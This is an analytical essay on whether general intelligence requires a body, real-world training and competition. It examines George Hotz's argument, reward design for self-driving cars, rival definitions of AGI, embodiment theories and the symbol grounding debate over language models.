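# Embodiment, real-world training and competition as prerequisites for general intelligence

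## The argument and the terms it uses

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform a very wide range of tasks, as humans do. Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about what a machine would need to match humans, and some hold that data and computation are not enough. The *body claim* is that general intelligence needs embodiment: sensors and actuators through which a system perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space. The *real-world claim* is that it needs a training signal from the real world, and the *competition claim* is that it needs competition with other agents. People often treat the three as one claim, but any of them could be true while the others are false. For example, a Go program that improves by playing against itself has a competitor but no body, while a robot arm that learns alone to sort parcels has a body and real-world data but no competitor.

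### Hotz's post

In September 2022 George Hotz, the founder of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, argued for all three claims in a short post on his blog, where he writes as geohot. The post is informal, and half of it is a reply to readers' comments, but few sources state the combined argument more directly.

Hotz defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a machine capable of taking (almost) any human job", and he derives most of the machine's physical requirements from that definition. It must have eyes and ears, since people without them cannot do every job. It must take up roughly as much space as a person, because the world is designed for that size. He has it run for sixteen hours a day and charge for eight. It must also remember, pursue goals, communicate with people and, most importantly, learn.

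Hotz begins his case for real-world training with a comma.ai robot that cannot yet stand up. He grants that engineers could write a controller for it by hand, or train one in simulation and transfer it to the machine. But the robot will then meet gravel, snow, banana peels and people trying to knock it over, and he asks whether the programmers put all those things in the simulator. He concludes that "the only way forward is on device learning", meaning that the robot learns on its own hardware as it moves about. He points to a Berkeley experiment, in which a robot dog learned to walk in 20 minutes on the real machine, as a sign that this can work.

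The robot also needs a goal. In trial-and-error learning, a reward function sets the goal by scoring the learner's behaviour. Hotz long had the question "What is the human reward function?" on his whiteboard. He argues that people learn much of what they find rewarding. For example, the sight of a line of white powder activates an addict's reward centres, although nobody's DNA specifies such lines. He thinks this learning builds on an inherited basis, which may include a drive to predict what comes next, curiosity, copying, and doing what others want. He doubts that anyone can learn this basis except through "millennia of multi agent survival competition".

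He concedes that a simulated body "can be fine" if it is humanoid and the simulator is extremely good. This weakens the real-world claim but not the body claim, since a simulated humanoid still has a body. He also concedes that simple hand-written rewards for standing or moving would do to begin with. But he sees no way to specify the complete reward even for driving, "never mind for life", so he thinks a machine has to do reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward) "with other real agents at some point".

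Other agents play two roles in this argument. Over evolutionary time, rivals shaped the inherited basis of human reward. During one machine's training, other agents are the people and vehicles it has to deal with, and most of them are not competing with it. Hotz moves between these roles without saying so, though only the first involves competition for survival.

### Loss, reward and simulator

A car on a highway is coming up behind a slow truck. Software drives, and a human sits ready to take over.

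One way to train the software is by imitation. Suppose a recording shows that a human driver at this moment turned the wheel 2 degrees to the left to begin passing, while the software would have turned it 5 degrees. A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong an output is. A simple one is the squared difference, which here is (5 − 2)² = 9. Training adjusts the software's internal numbers to reduce the average loss over many recordings. This method requires a right answer for every moment, which the human driver supplies here.

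Language models learn by *next-word prediction*, which works the same way except that the text itself contains the right answers. Given "the truck braked, so the driver slowed", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the next word in the text is "down" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the usual loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69; if the model gave it only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Nobody has to label the text, so the training data can be enormous. A text-trained model is one whose initial training data are text alone, even if some trial-and-error training comes afterwards. The same method also works on video. In June 2023, George Hotz said that comma.ai was "building drive GPT basically", a model that predicts the next frame of driving footage (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for George Hotz*).

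A *reward* scores what happened after the learner acted. It does not reveal which action would have been better. If the car brakes hard behind the truck and the passenger grabs the wheel, a low reward registers that something went wrong, and the learner has to find out by further attempts whether the fault lay in the braking, the speed beforehand or the failure to change lanes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard formalism. A policy π is a rule that gives, for each situation, a probability for every possible action. Each step of a drive, from state $s_t$ through action $a_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, earns a reward R, and the total over a whole drive τ is the return:

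$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = E[G(\tau)]$. Engineers in planning and control minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign flipped, so loss and reward are mathematically similar. Hotz writes only about reward, but his question of where the number comes from applies to anything that training maximises or minimises. The more general term *learned loss* means a loss or reward function produced by learning or evolution rather than written by hand.

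Trial and error on a real highway is dangerous, so driving companies use a *simulator*, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Programmers can write one from the geometry of roads and cameras, or train one on recordings, which is called a *world model*. Hotz's 2023 plan was to turn the next-frame predictor into a simulator and run reinforcement learning inside it. The reward would depend on whether a human would have disengaged, that is, switched the system off and taken the wheel, rather than on whether the car had driven as a human would. He admitted that comma.ai had not yet done this.

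Others have since built versions of it. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a driving model proposes a trajectory, and a learned simulator returns the next state and a reward. comma.ai took a slightly different route. Goff, Hogan and colleagues, including Hotz, trained a driving policy in simulators built from real driving data (*Learning to Drive from a World Model*, 2025). With *openpilot 0.11*, the company released a policy trained entirely in a learned simulator, but that policy imitates actions the world model suggests and receives no reward. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), learning inside a world model takes far less experience but makes the policy's performance depend on the model's accuracy and bias.

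Learned simulators also make it less clear what counts as real-world training. The recordings come from real roads, but the policy trained on them may not drive on one until its training is finished. If "a training signal from the real world" includes recordings, comma.ai's software has one, and arguably so does a language model, since people wrote its text. In his 2022 post, Hotz asks for a machine that learns from the consequences of its own actions in the physical world, which is a much stronger requirement.

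### The competition argument in four premises

Of the three claims, the one about competition has the longest chain of reasoning behind it. Spelled out, it runs:

1. No one can write down a complete reward for general behaviour.
2. So the reward must be learned.
3. A learned reward needs an outside check, a test that does not depend on the reward itself.
4. Only competition with other agents supplies a check that is broad enough and keeps getting harder.

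Hotz asserts versions of premises 1, 2 and 4 in his post, but not premise 3. Without premise 3, it is not obvious why a learned reward would need rivals.

Driving shows why premise 1 is plausible. Knox and colleagues list what a full reward would have to measure: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer must combine these into one number, although the people affected weigh them differently and driving culture varies by region. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds weather and the difference between city streets and other roads. Shortcuts can have perverse results. One published reward function penalised lane changes, presumably to discourage weaving. Suppose a car earns 1 point per second of progress and loses 5 for each lane change, and a pedestrian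 is walking along the edge of the road. Moving over and back within ten seconds earns 10 − 10 = 0 points. Staying in the lane and passing close to the pedestrian earns 10, so a learner that maximises this reward will do that.

However, premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 alone. Nobody can write a *complete* reward, but if an incomplete one is good enough, the reward need not be learned. Human drivers, for example, manage without agreeing on how many minutes of delay are as bad as a scratched door.

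*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), a paper on driving, gives a small working example of premises 2 and 3. A "code agent" writes the reward function as a program, a reinforcement learner trains on it, and a separate fitness function F scores the resulting drives. The aim is to find the reward whose trained policy gets the highest F. Without F, a program that gave full marks for parking on the shoulder would be as good as any other. The researchers set F, the outside check, to the rate at which the car completes its task.

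But people chose that F, so premise 1 applies to it as much as to the reward it checks. A success rate leaves out comfort, fuel use and stress on other drivers. If something learned replaced F, it would need its own check, and so on until we reached a test that nobody has to write out. Survival is one such test. Another is whether a passenger grabs the wheel, since passengers can dislike how a car drives without having a theory of good driving. For narrower matters, a short written test may be enough, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs.

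Premise 4 therefore has to rule out every other check that is broad enough and can be made harder indefinitely. If one exists, the conclusion fails even if premises 1 to 3 are correct. The premise is appealing because an opponent that learns keeps setting new problems, whereas a fixed set of driving tests can't distinguish candidates once they all pass. The four premises, if true, would still not support the body claim or the real-world claim, because agents can compete inside a computer.

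### What "prerequisite" can mean

Hotz's wording slides between four kinds of requirement, and each needs different evidence.

When he writes that AGI "must have" eyes and ears, he means that this follows logically from his definition of AGI as a machine that can take any human job. Such a machine can take a truck driver's job, so it must have some way to see the road and work the controls. Experiments have no bearing on this claim, and anyone who rejects it has to reject the definition.

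"The only way forward" here means necessary in practice. A programmer could in principle put every bump and banana peel into a simulator, but Hotz thinks nobody will manage it. A single robot that trained only in simulation and then coped with gravel would be strong evidence against him. Simulators can already reproduce more of the conditions he lists, and Waymo's can produce snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026). Failures to build such a robot support him only weakly, because the next attempt may succeed.

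Elsewhere he says that embodiment "helps", since a machine with a humanlike body could learn by watching people on YouTube. This is a claim about the speed or cost of learning, so a system without a body could still reach general intelligence, but more slowly. Testing the claim means giving two learners the same data and only one of them a body.

Finally, Hotz expects artificial life to learn the basics on its own hardware, then watch people, then practise, because "this is what human learning looks like". That reason only describes how learning happened in animals. Every human truck driver learned to walk before learning to drive, but comma.ai's software drives without ever having walked. The competition claim is the most vulnerable to this confusion between how something happened and how it must happen. Few people dispute that human drives evolved under competition, but Hotz also thinks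 there is no other way to get them. That is a claim of practical necessity, and he gives no argument for it.

### Rival definitions of general intelligence

How much has to be proved also depends on how general intelligence is defined. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing definitions by whether the machine must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count.

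Hotz defines general intelligence by what a machine can do, and requires it to do nearly all human jobs. OpenAI's charter is less demanding, requiring systems to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Whether a machine without hands could qualify depends on how much of that work is physical. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, speaks of any *cognitive* task that humans can do, which seems to exclude locomotion and so remove the easy argument for requiring a body.

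Even on Hotz's definition, the easy argument shows only that the finished machine needs a body to work with, not that it needed one to become intelligent. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, describes language models that operate a robot as a tool, much as they would use a calculator, and thinks the limitations that kept them from full control are starting to disappear. A model that learned from text and was later given a robot body for warehouse work would meet the job requirement, but it would contradict the body claim if that claim is about learning. Hotz may no longer hold this definition. According to TBPN Digest's *George Hotz* (2025), an unofficial summary of an interview, he now calls AGI a meaningless marketing term and thinks factories need arms fixed to a table, not humanoids.

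Goldfeder and colleagues would measure intelligence by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This would remove eyes, ears and an eight-hour charge from the definition and turn each of the three claims into a comparison. A defender of the body claim would have to show that learners without bodies pick up new tasks more slowly across a wide range of tasks, not just physical ones. Defending the competition claim would require evidence that learners adapt faster when they face rivals than when their performance is checked in some other way.

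In the same paper, Yann LeCun and his co-authors argue that evolution made humans specialists in what survival required, and that people feel general only because they cannot see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is a great chess player by human standards but a poor one by a computer's. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. But if LeCun and his co-authors are right, survival competition explains why human intelligence is narrow, so it is strange for Hotz to prescribe it as a way to make intelligence general.

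The writer Robin Sloan uses a permissive definition of AGI. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he says AGI has already arrived, because language models are general-purpose in a way that no earlier AI system was. By that definition, nothing those models did without can be a prerequisite for AGI. Under Hotz's definition, a model that writes well but cannot drive a truck does not yet count as AGI, so it is not a counterexample to the argument.

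## What counts as having a body

Testing the claim that general intelligence requires a body means first deciding what a body is, and researchers' answers range from a living organism to an internet router. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complained that nobody seemed able to define embodiment without including trivial cases, such as merely sitting in a complicated environment. Much of the argument since then depends on four notions that are easy to confuse.

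A body's sensors and actuators can be physical (*physical embodiment*) or exist only inside a program (*simulated embodiment*). A simulated body is a list of positions, masses and joint angles, and the simulator calculates what happens when a foot touches the ground. Like a physical body, it has a size, a location and limits on how it can move. *Interaction through digital tools*, such as running commands or opening web pages, also lets a program act and observe the results, but it doesn't give the program a body with these properties.

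*Grounding* is a connection between symbols and the things they refer to. For someone who has burned a hand on a stove, the word "hot" is connected to that experience, not only to other words. Sensors are one way to make this connection, but there may be others, so a system without a body might still have grounding.

### Five cases

| Case | Physical body | Simulated body | Digital tools | Grounding |
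|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Yes: cameras, steering, brakes | No | Not essential | Yes: "pedestrian" corresponds to something its cameras detect |
| Simulated humanoid | No | Yes | No | Only in the simulated world |
| Coding agent in a terminal | No | No | Yes | In files and programs; disputed for a word like "banana" |
| Person paralysed from birth | Yes, with little or no movement | No | Optional | Yes, through the senses |
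| Chess program | No | No | No, beyond sending moves | In board positions, if the rules of a game count as something outside the symbols |

The coding agent is the hardest to place. It edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again, so it gets feedback on its own actions. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) treats anything as embodied if it can perceive, interact with and learn from its environment, such as a router that adapts to network traffic. By that standard, a coding agent that learned from its failed tests would have a body. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) also starts from feedback between a system and its surroundings, and it accepts simulated systems. But it requires a body with a shape and physical constraints, which the coding agent lacks. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*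 (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) restricts embodiment to spatial presence in the physical world, which excludes even the simulated humanoid.

The meaning of the body claim depends on how "body" is defined. Under the router definition, a language model in a data centre could count as having a body if it had some tools and a way to learn from using them. The claim may then be true, but it is very different from what George Hotz meant. If a body needs sensors and actuators in some kind of space, the coding agent has no body, and everything it learns to do is potential evidence against the claim.

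Fellous and colleagues also say that an embodied system must have an identity that persists over time. The simulated humanoid may fail this condition, because during training a simulator typically stands it back up after each fall and starts again as if nothing had happened.

People paralysed from birth can have general intelligence without ever having walked or held a cup, so versions of the body claim that require every learner to walk and handle things are too strong. These people can usually still see and hear, and they have some way to act, if only by speaking or moving their eyes. A defender can reply that they inherited brains that evolved in animals that moved. But that moves the requirement from the individual to its ancestors, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a machine. One candidate is human writing, which passes on some of what other people learned with their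 bodies.

A driverless car has a body but can do little except drive, so a body is not sufficient for general intelligence. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) point out in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that nobody would claim a superhuman chess algorithm can do anything but play chess. Such an algorithm also has no body, which is compatible with the claim that general intelligence requires one but hardly supports it, since the designers built the algorithm for one game and gave it no chance to learn anything else.

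### Brooks and the embodied tradition

The embodied approach to AI developed in the 1980s, partly in reaction to programs that reasoned over symbolic descriptions of the world. In a typical robot that used such programs, one module turned camera images into a description, another used the description to make a plan, and a third carried out the plan. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought this was the wrong way to divide the problem.

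*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots built from components that each connect perception to action and run in parallel. For example, one component might steer the robot away from nearby objects while another occasionally sends it in a new direction. Together they can get it around an office without collisions, although neither contains a map. Brooks reported that a series of his mobile robots operated without supervision in standard offices. The University at Buffalo's course notes *Brooks* (2003) summarise his principle as using the world as its own model. The robot keeps looking at its surroundings instead of consulting a stored description of them.

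In a companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks named embodiment and situatedness as two cornerstones of the new approach. Situatedness means dealing directly with the world rather than with descriptions of it. He also argued that human-level intelligence evolved gradually from abilities that many other animals still have, and the paper suggests that studying those abilities "may well provide constraints" on theories of higher thought. This is a good reason to build insect-like robots before attempting human-level intelligence, but a much weaker reason to think that no other starting point could work.

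In reply, Oren Etzioni agreed that researchers should build complete agents in real-world environments but denied that those environments had to be physical. In *Intelligence without Robots* he proposed using operating systems and databases instead, where experiments are cheaper and need less specialised skill. He was arguing about where to do research rather than what intelligence requires, but a coding agent works in the kind of environment he described.

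Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further than Brooks in *The Embodied Mind*, also published in 1991. In *Do you remember learning to ride a bike?*, Travis traces the rise of *enactivism* to this book. Enactivism is the view that an organism's world takes shape through its own perception and action, and that the mind does not build an inner picture of a ready-made world. Colour is one of the book's examples. The colours an animal sees depend on its visual system as well as on the light, so animals with different eyes see different colours in the same meadow.

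Brooks and the enactivists can both say that intelligence needs a body, but they would give up the claim under different conditions. If Brooks's argument is about the best way to build intelligent machines, an intelligent machine built another way would refute it. An enactivist who regards bodily activity as part of thinking itself can deny that such a machine thinks, however many problems it solves. This version of the claim is very hard to test, and it may not conflict with any prediction about what a machine without a body could learn to do.

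### The functionalist view

Functionalists hold that intelligence is information processing of the right kind, whatever carries it out. Ma and Narayanan trace this view in AI to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1976 that a suitably organised system for manipulating symbols has everything that general intelligent action requires. The view is attractive because the same program gives the same answer on different hardware. Ma and Narayanan use this fact to answer the objection that computers already have bodies because they are physical objects. A computer takes up space, but its location and casing play no part in the computation.

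A functionalist could still think that intelligence requires a body, because the right kind of information processing might develop only in systems that move around and bump into things. Replacing a robot's processor can leave its information processing unchanged, but removing its cameras and wheels changes the information available to it. Functionalism does conflict with the view that only living tissue can be intelligent. It also makes it easier to accept a simulated body as a substitute for a physical one, provided the simulation supplies the right information.

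### Intelligence with grounding but no body

Ma and Narayanan argue that grounding is necessary for intelligence and a body is not. Their argument, slightly rearranged, runs as follows:

1. Any agent that has motivation, can predict, understands causality and learns from experience is intelligent.
2. A digital agent with grounding can have all four properties.
3. So intelligence does not require a body.
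4. Motivation, causality and learning from experience each require grounding, and prediction alone is not enough for intelligence.
5. So intelligence requires grounding.

They defend premise 2 one property at a time. Language models already predict well. Motivation requires a ranking of states as better or worse, which can come from outside feedback such as human ratings of a model's answers. An agent can learn about causes by acting in any environment with consistent rules and observing what changes. For learning from experience, they cite programs that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by trial and error.

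In their example, a language model on the internet has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work it can sell, such as code fixes, builds small software products, tracks which method pays best and does more of it. A cooperative human transfers money and gets the agent past identity checks and bot detection, but all the ideas must come from the agent. This is a less pure case of intelligence without a body than it first seems, since the agent relies on the human's hands and legal identity. Still, relying on them to get access to a website is very different from needing a body to learn.

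The bigger difficulty is with premise 1. Ma and Narayanan derived their four properties from five existing definitions of intelligence, one of which refers to achieving goals "in a wide range of environments". But none of the four properties requires that range. A chess program that learns by playing against itself prefers winning to losing, predicts how the game will go, discovers what its moves lead to and improves with experience. It arguably has all four properties, but it can only play chess. The argument could therefore be sound for intelligence without establishing anything about *general* intelligence. Adding breadth as a fifth property would fix this, but defending premise 2 would then require showing that a digital agent can learn a very wide range of tasks without a body, which is the point in dispute.

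Some physical knowledge, such as how a full glass behaves when tipped, may be hard to get without a body. Ma and Narayanan reply that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, so an agent whose environment consists of files doesn't need this knowledge. Anyone who thinks general intelligence includes such knowledge will reject that reply. Ma and Narayanan's result also depends on how they define embodiment. Under the router definition, their internet agent has a body, so the same thought experiment no longer supports step 3. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

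The claim about grounding needs stronger support than the claim about bodies. If the four properties are *sufficient* for intelligence, one possible agent that has them without a body would establish step 3. Step 5 says that nothing without grounding could be intelligent, so it requires at least some of the properties to be *necessary*. To close this gap, Ma and Narayanan say that prediction alone could not satisfy any of their five definitions, but this conclusion again depends on whether the definitions are right.

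They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build, and that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. But they conclude that intelligence without a body is possible in principle. Hotz could agree with that and still think nobody will achieve it.

### Inferring necessity from known examples

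Fellous and colleagues, whose report came out of a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers in August 2025, reach the opposite view. Their argument has three steps:

1. The only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies.
2. If intelligence is adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment, many animals have it, and their abilities are continuous with ours.
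3. So a body is probably necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient.

They present step 3 as a hypothesis, and Paolo and colleagues make the same observation about known examples more cautiously, as a sign that bodies are a solid foundation for learning. The observation is true, but consider how likely it would be if bodies were *not* necessary. Until recently every candidate for intelligence was an animal, and evolution cannot produce an animal without a body. Let E be the observation that every agreed example has a body. Then:

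$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{a body is necessary})}{P(E \mid \text{a body is not necessary})} \approx \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

A ratio of 1 means that E should not change anyone's confidence in the body claim. The agreed examples also all have cells, a metabolism and a common ancestor, so treating shared traits as requirements would make each of these a requirement for intelligence too.

Fellous and colleagues have already dropped one such requirement by including simulated systems in their definition of embodiment, although none of the agreed examples is a simulation. If a simulated body can replace a living one, we need a reason to think a feature matters beyond the fact that all the examples share it. Their second step does not provide one, since defining intelligence in terms of survival and reproduction comes close to requiring an organism from the start.

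The word "agreed" also limits what we can learn from the examples. Language models are the obvious candidates for intelligence without a body, but however capable they become, they cannot be on the list while people disagree about them. Fellous and colleagues accept that such models may already show "simulated general intelligence" and suggest that a body may be the key to the actual kind. Unless the actual kind can learn or do something that the simulated kind cannot, this is a disagreement about what to call the models.

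Fellous and colleagues give a better reason elsewhere in the report. An agent that explores an environment, changes it and is changed by it gains experience from which it can learn how that environment behaves. Researchers can test this mechanism by comparing learners that act with learners that only watch. A benefit from acting would support the claim that general intelligence requires a body only if it came from having a body rather than from acting in general, because a coding agent also changes its environment and sees what happens.

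### Tasks that need hands

Another argument for bodies rests on the meaning of "general". In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient in June 2025, Brown University doctoral student Benjamin Spiegel argues that AGI must be general across all domains, and so must at least be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. He contrasts these tasks with the board game Othello, which two people can play entirely with pen and paper because the pieces only stand for moves in a system of symbols, whereas a physical task like sweeping a floor can't be done that way.

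As with Hotz's job-based definition, needing a body to do the work is different from needing one to become intelligent. A mechanic who loses the use of her arms can no longer repair a car herself, but she can still listen to the engine and tell an apprentice which bolt to loosen, and she is no less intelligent than before. A person paralysed from birth has never untied a knot, but a good definition of general intelligence would not exclude that person. A sensible requirement would be that a person or machine could do the task, or learn it, given a working body.

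Tan and Jaiswal anticipate the objection that movement belongs to robotics and not to general intelligence. They answer that one could also exclude vision and language on the same grounds, leaving only abstract reasoning, and that decades of early AI research showed how much this leaves out. They also argue that planning itself depends on the body. A route is feasible only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor can bear the weight, so a child-sized robot will need different plans from one the size of a truck. This is true, but it shows only that a planner must *know* about the body it controls. It is easy to tell a planner the body's height and weight, but harder to describe how a wet plate feels just before it slips, and their argument is stronger for knowledge of this second kind.

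*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) questions the separation of intellect from physical skill. Alan Turing liked his imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, partly because it drew a fairly sharp line between the two. Pothos and Widdows connect that line to a tradition of written examinations, under which someone who wrote a description of a broken boiler and ordered the parts was considered more intelligent than the person who mended it. They are right that mending a boiler takes intelligence. That is a reason to include practical problems in the definition of intelligence, but it does not settle how a machine could learn to solve them.

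Spiegel's argument allows for the distinction between doing and learning. He says that physical tasks require intelligence situated in "something like a physical world model", meaning the ability to predict how the physical world will change. A body might be the best or only practical way to acquire such a model, but showing this would require evidence about learning. Spiegel thinks that language models have mostly memorised rules about symbols instead, which is a claim about how they work rather than whether they have bodies.

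Tan and Jaiswal also think that, because there is no accepted test for AGI, most discerning researchers would not be convinced a system had achieved it until the system had successfully controlled a robot in the real world, without a script, for an extended period. A robot that coped for a year in strangers' kitchens would be impressive evidence of general intelligence even if it had learned its skills from text or in a simulator.

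### A more moderate body claim

Bakshi, who works at an Indian law firm, is sympathetic to embodiment but more cautious in the July 2026 preprint *What General Intelligence Requires*. Bakshi lists 23 proposed constraints on general intelligence and examines six in detail, including embodiment. Bakshi concludes that the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence", and defends the moderate claim that embodied grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot.

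Bakshi supports this with two lines of research on people. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience. For example, we speak of *grasping* an idea and think of "more" as "up". The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients who could still reason logically but made poor decisions because they had lost access to the bodily signals that normally accompany a choice. Bakshi also points out that robots controlled by language models reverse the human order of development by acquiring concepts from text and images before they learn to move a body.

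These findings suggest that human thought depends on the body in more ways than functionalists once assumed. However, even the moderate claim, that language training cannot provide certain structures, goes further than the findings, which describe how humans acquired those structures. A learner that never had a body might acquire them another way, perhaps with far more data, or might manage with different ones. Bakshi acknowledges that human intelligence is the only available example of general intelligence and that some of its features may be accidental. Studying more humans is unlikely to show which features are accidental, because nearly all people learned to talk while they were also learning to see, touch and move.

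## Whether words can be understood without senses

Most people who know the word "banana" have seen, held or eaten one, but a text-trained model was trained on the word only as it appears among other words. If text alone isn't enough to understand words, such a model lacks a large part of general intelligence, and a machine would need at least some sensors. One of the main reasons for giving a machine a body disappears if text is enough. Philosophers have argued about this mostly through thought experiments. More recently, psychologists have studied what blind people know about appearance, and computer scientists have looked for representations of colour, geography and board games inside language models.

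### The Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds other strings, looks those up, and never finds out what any of them mean. A person who already speaks another language might eventually succeed, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. Harnad thought that someone learning a *first* language this way would have no chance, and that a purely symbolic computer program was in the same position. His argument runs roughly as follows:

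1. A symbolic program manipulates symbols by their shapes and has access to nothing else.
2. Defining a symbol in terms of others conveys a meaning only if some of the others already have one.
3. So some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols.
4. That something is the ability to recognise, through the senses, the things that the symbols stand for.

The argument requires sensory experience for only some words. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions? (2008)* examines how many words a learner would have to know before definitions could supply the rest, and Harnad later put the number at about 1,000. He proposed that a machine should acquire such words by recording the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, learning which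 features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attaching names to the resulting categories.

One objection is that a language model is not the kind of program premise 1 describes. Harnad himself said in 1990 that neural networks were not symbol systems, and he hoped they would learn categories. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls the symbol grounding problem ill-posed because it wrongly assumes that the mind is a symbol system. But replacing symbols with lists of numbers does not by itself connect the word "banana" to the fruit if the numbers come entirely from text.

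Premise 2 is more vulnerable. A dictionary gives only a short definition of each word, but a large collection of text shows how people use the word in millions of situations. In these texts, people peel bananas, slip on the skins and complain when the fruit turns brown. The cryptologists' success suggests that patterns of use can lead to meaning, although cryptologists already know a world they can match the patterns against. People disagree most about Premise 4, because a word might be connected to things through other people's senses rather than the learner's own.

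### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk well, but then the islander describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks for advice on building one. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail, because it has never encountered a coconut or learned what the word refers to.

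Their argument depends on three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
2. The octopus, like a language model, observes only the expressions.
3. Nobody can work out the intentions from the expressions alone.

The argument also predicts that such a learner will eventually reveal its lack of understanding. Bender and Koller asked the language model GPT-2 for help with a similar emergency, a bear attack, and its replies were useless. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that later models often give plausible answers to such questions, and in their retelling the islanders may never notice the switch.

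That doesn't refute premise 3, since a system that understands nothing could still give a plausible answer, but it removes the easiest reason for believing the premise. The story also makes the octopus's task harder than a language model's. The octopus has listened to two people chatting, while a model's training data include physics lessons, descriptions of coconuts and instructions from people who have built catapults. How much a learner could work out from all this is an empirical question, and our intuitions about an octopus are a poor guide to the answer.

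Someone who accepts premise 1 can still deny that fluent output means anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that the same words can express different thoughts on different occasions, and that only the speaker's intention settles which thought they express. "I'll wait by the bank", for example, could be about a river or a building. The paper claims that language models lack the necessary intentions because training on text alone gives them no information about rivers, buildings or anything else. This assumes that text doesn't carry such information, which is the point in dispute.

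### Thought without sensation

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers says he thinks there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything. He thinks it could reason about logic, mathematics and itself. The philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case in the eleventh century. He described a man who comes into existence floating in empty space, with no sensations, and argued that the man would still be aware of his own existence. If Chalmers is right, a language model's lack of senses does not show that it cannot think or understand.

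This conclusion is fairly modest, because a pure thinker can be possible without any existing model being one. Mathematics is also the subject that best supports it. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who otherwise deny that relations between words are enough to give them meaning, make an exception for words like "and" and "but", whose whole meaning is how they connect sentences. Words like "red" and "heavy" are much harder to explain this way. A being that could prove theorems without any idea of what heavy things are like would be able to think, but its intelligence would not be very general.

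### Whether training history can connect words to things

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show how a text-trained model could represent things like uranium and dogs. They separate two kinds of grounding that Harnad's proposal treats as one. *Sensorimotor grounding* links a word to sensory representations inside the system, such as stored images of dogs. *Referential grounding* links it to actual dogs. A stored image is itself a representation, so we still have to explain what makes it an image of a dog and not just a pattern of numbers.

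To separate the two, they imagine millions of people fitted at birth with implants that record everything they see, hear and do. A neural network then trains on the recordings by predicting the next few seconds at a time. It would connect the word "dog" to barking, fur and the movements of stroking a dog. Yet, like a language model, it would learn only from records of other people's interactions with the world. The records would contain far more information than text does, but that is a difference of degree. Anyone who says that learning from records rules out reference would have to accept that this network's words don't refer to anything either.

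On their account, two conditions together connect a representation to a thing, both drawn from philosophical theories of biological representation. The first is that an internal state carries information about the thing, even through a long chain of causes. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. On this view, a language model adds another link to the chain. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) attributes any such connection to the traces that people leave in language when they talk about things.

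The second condition is that evolution or learning selected the state *because* it carried that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't be wrong about fire. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution selected them for doing so. If one fires when there is no edge, that is an error, because the neuron has failed to do what it was selected for.

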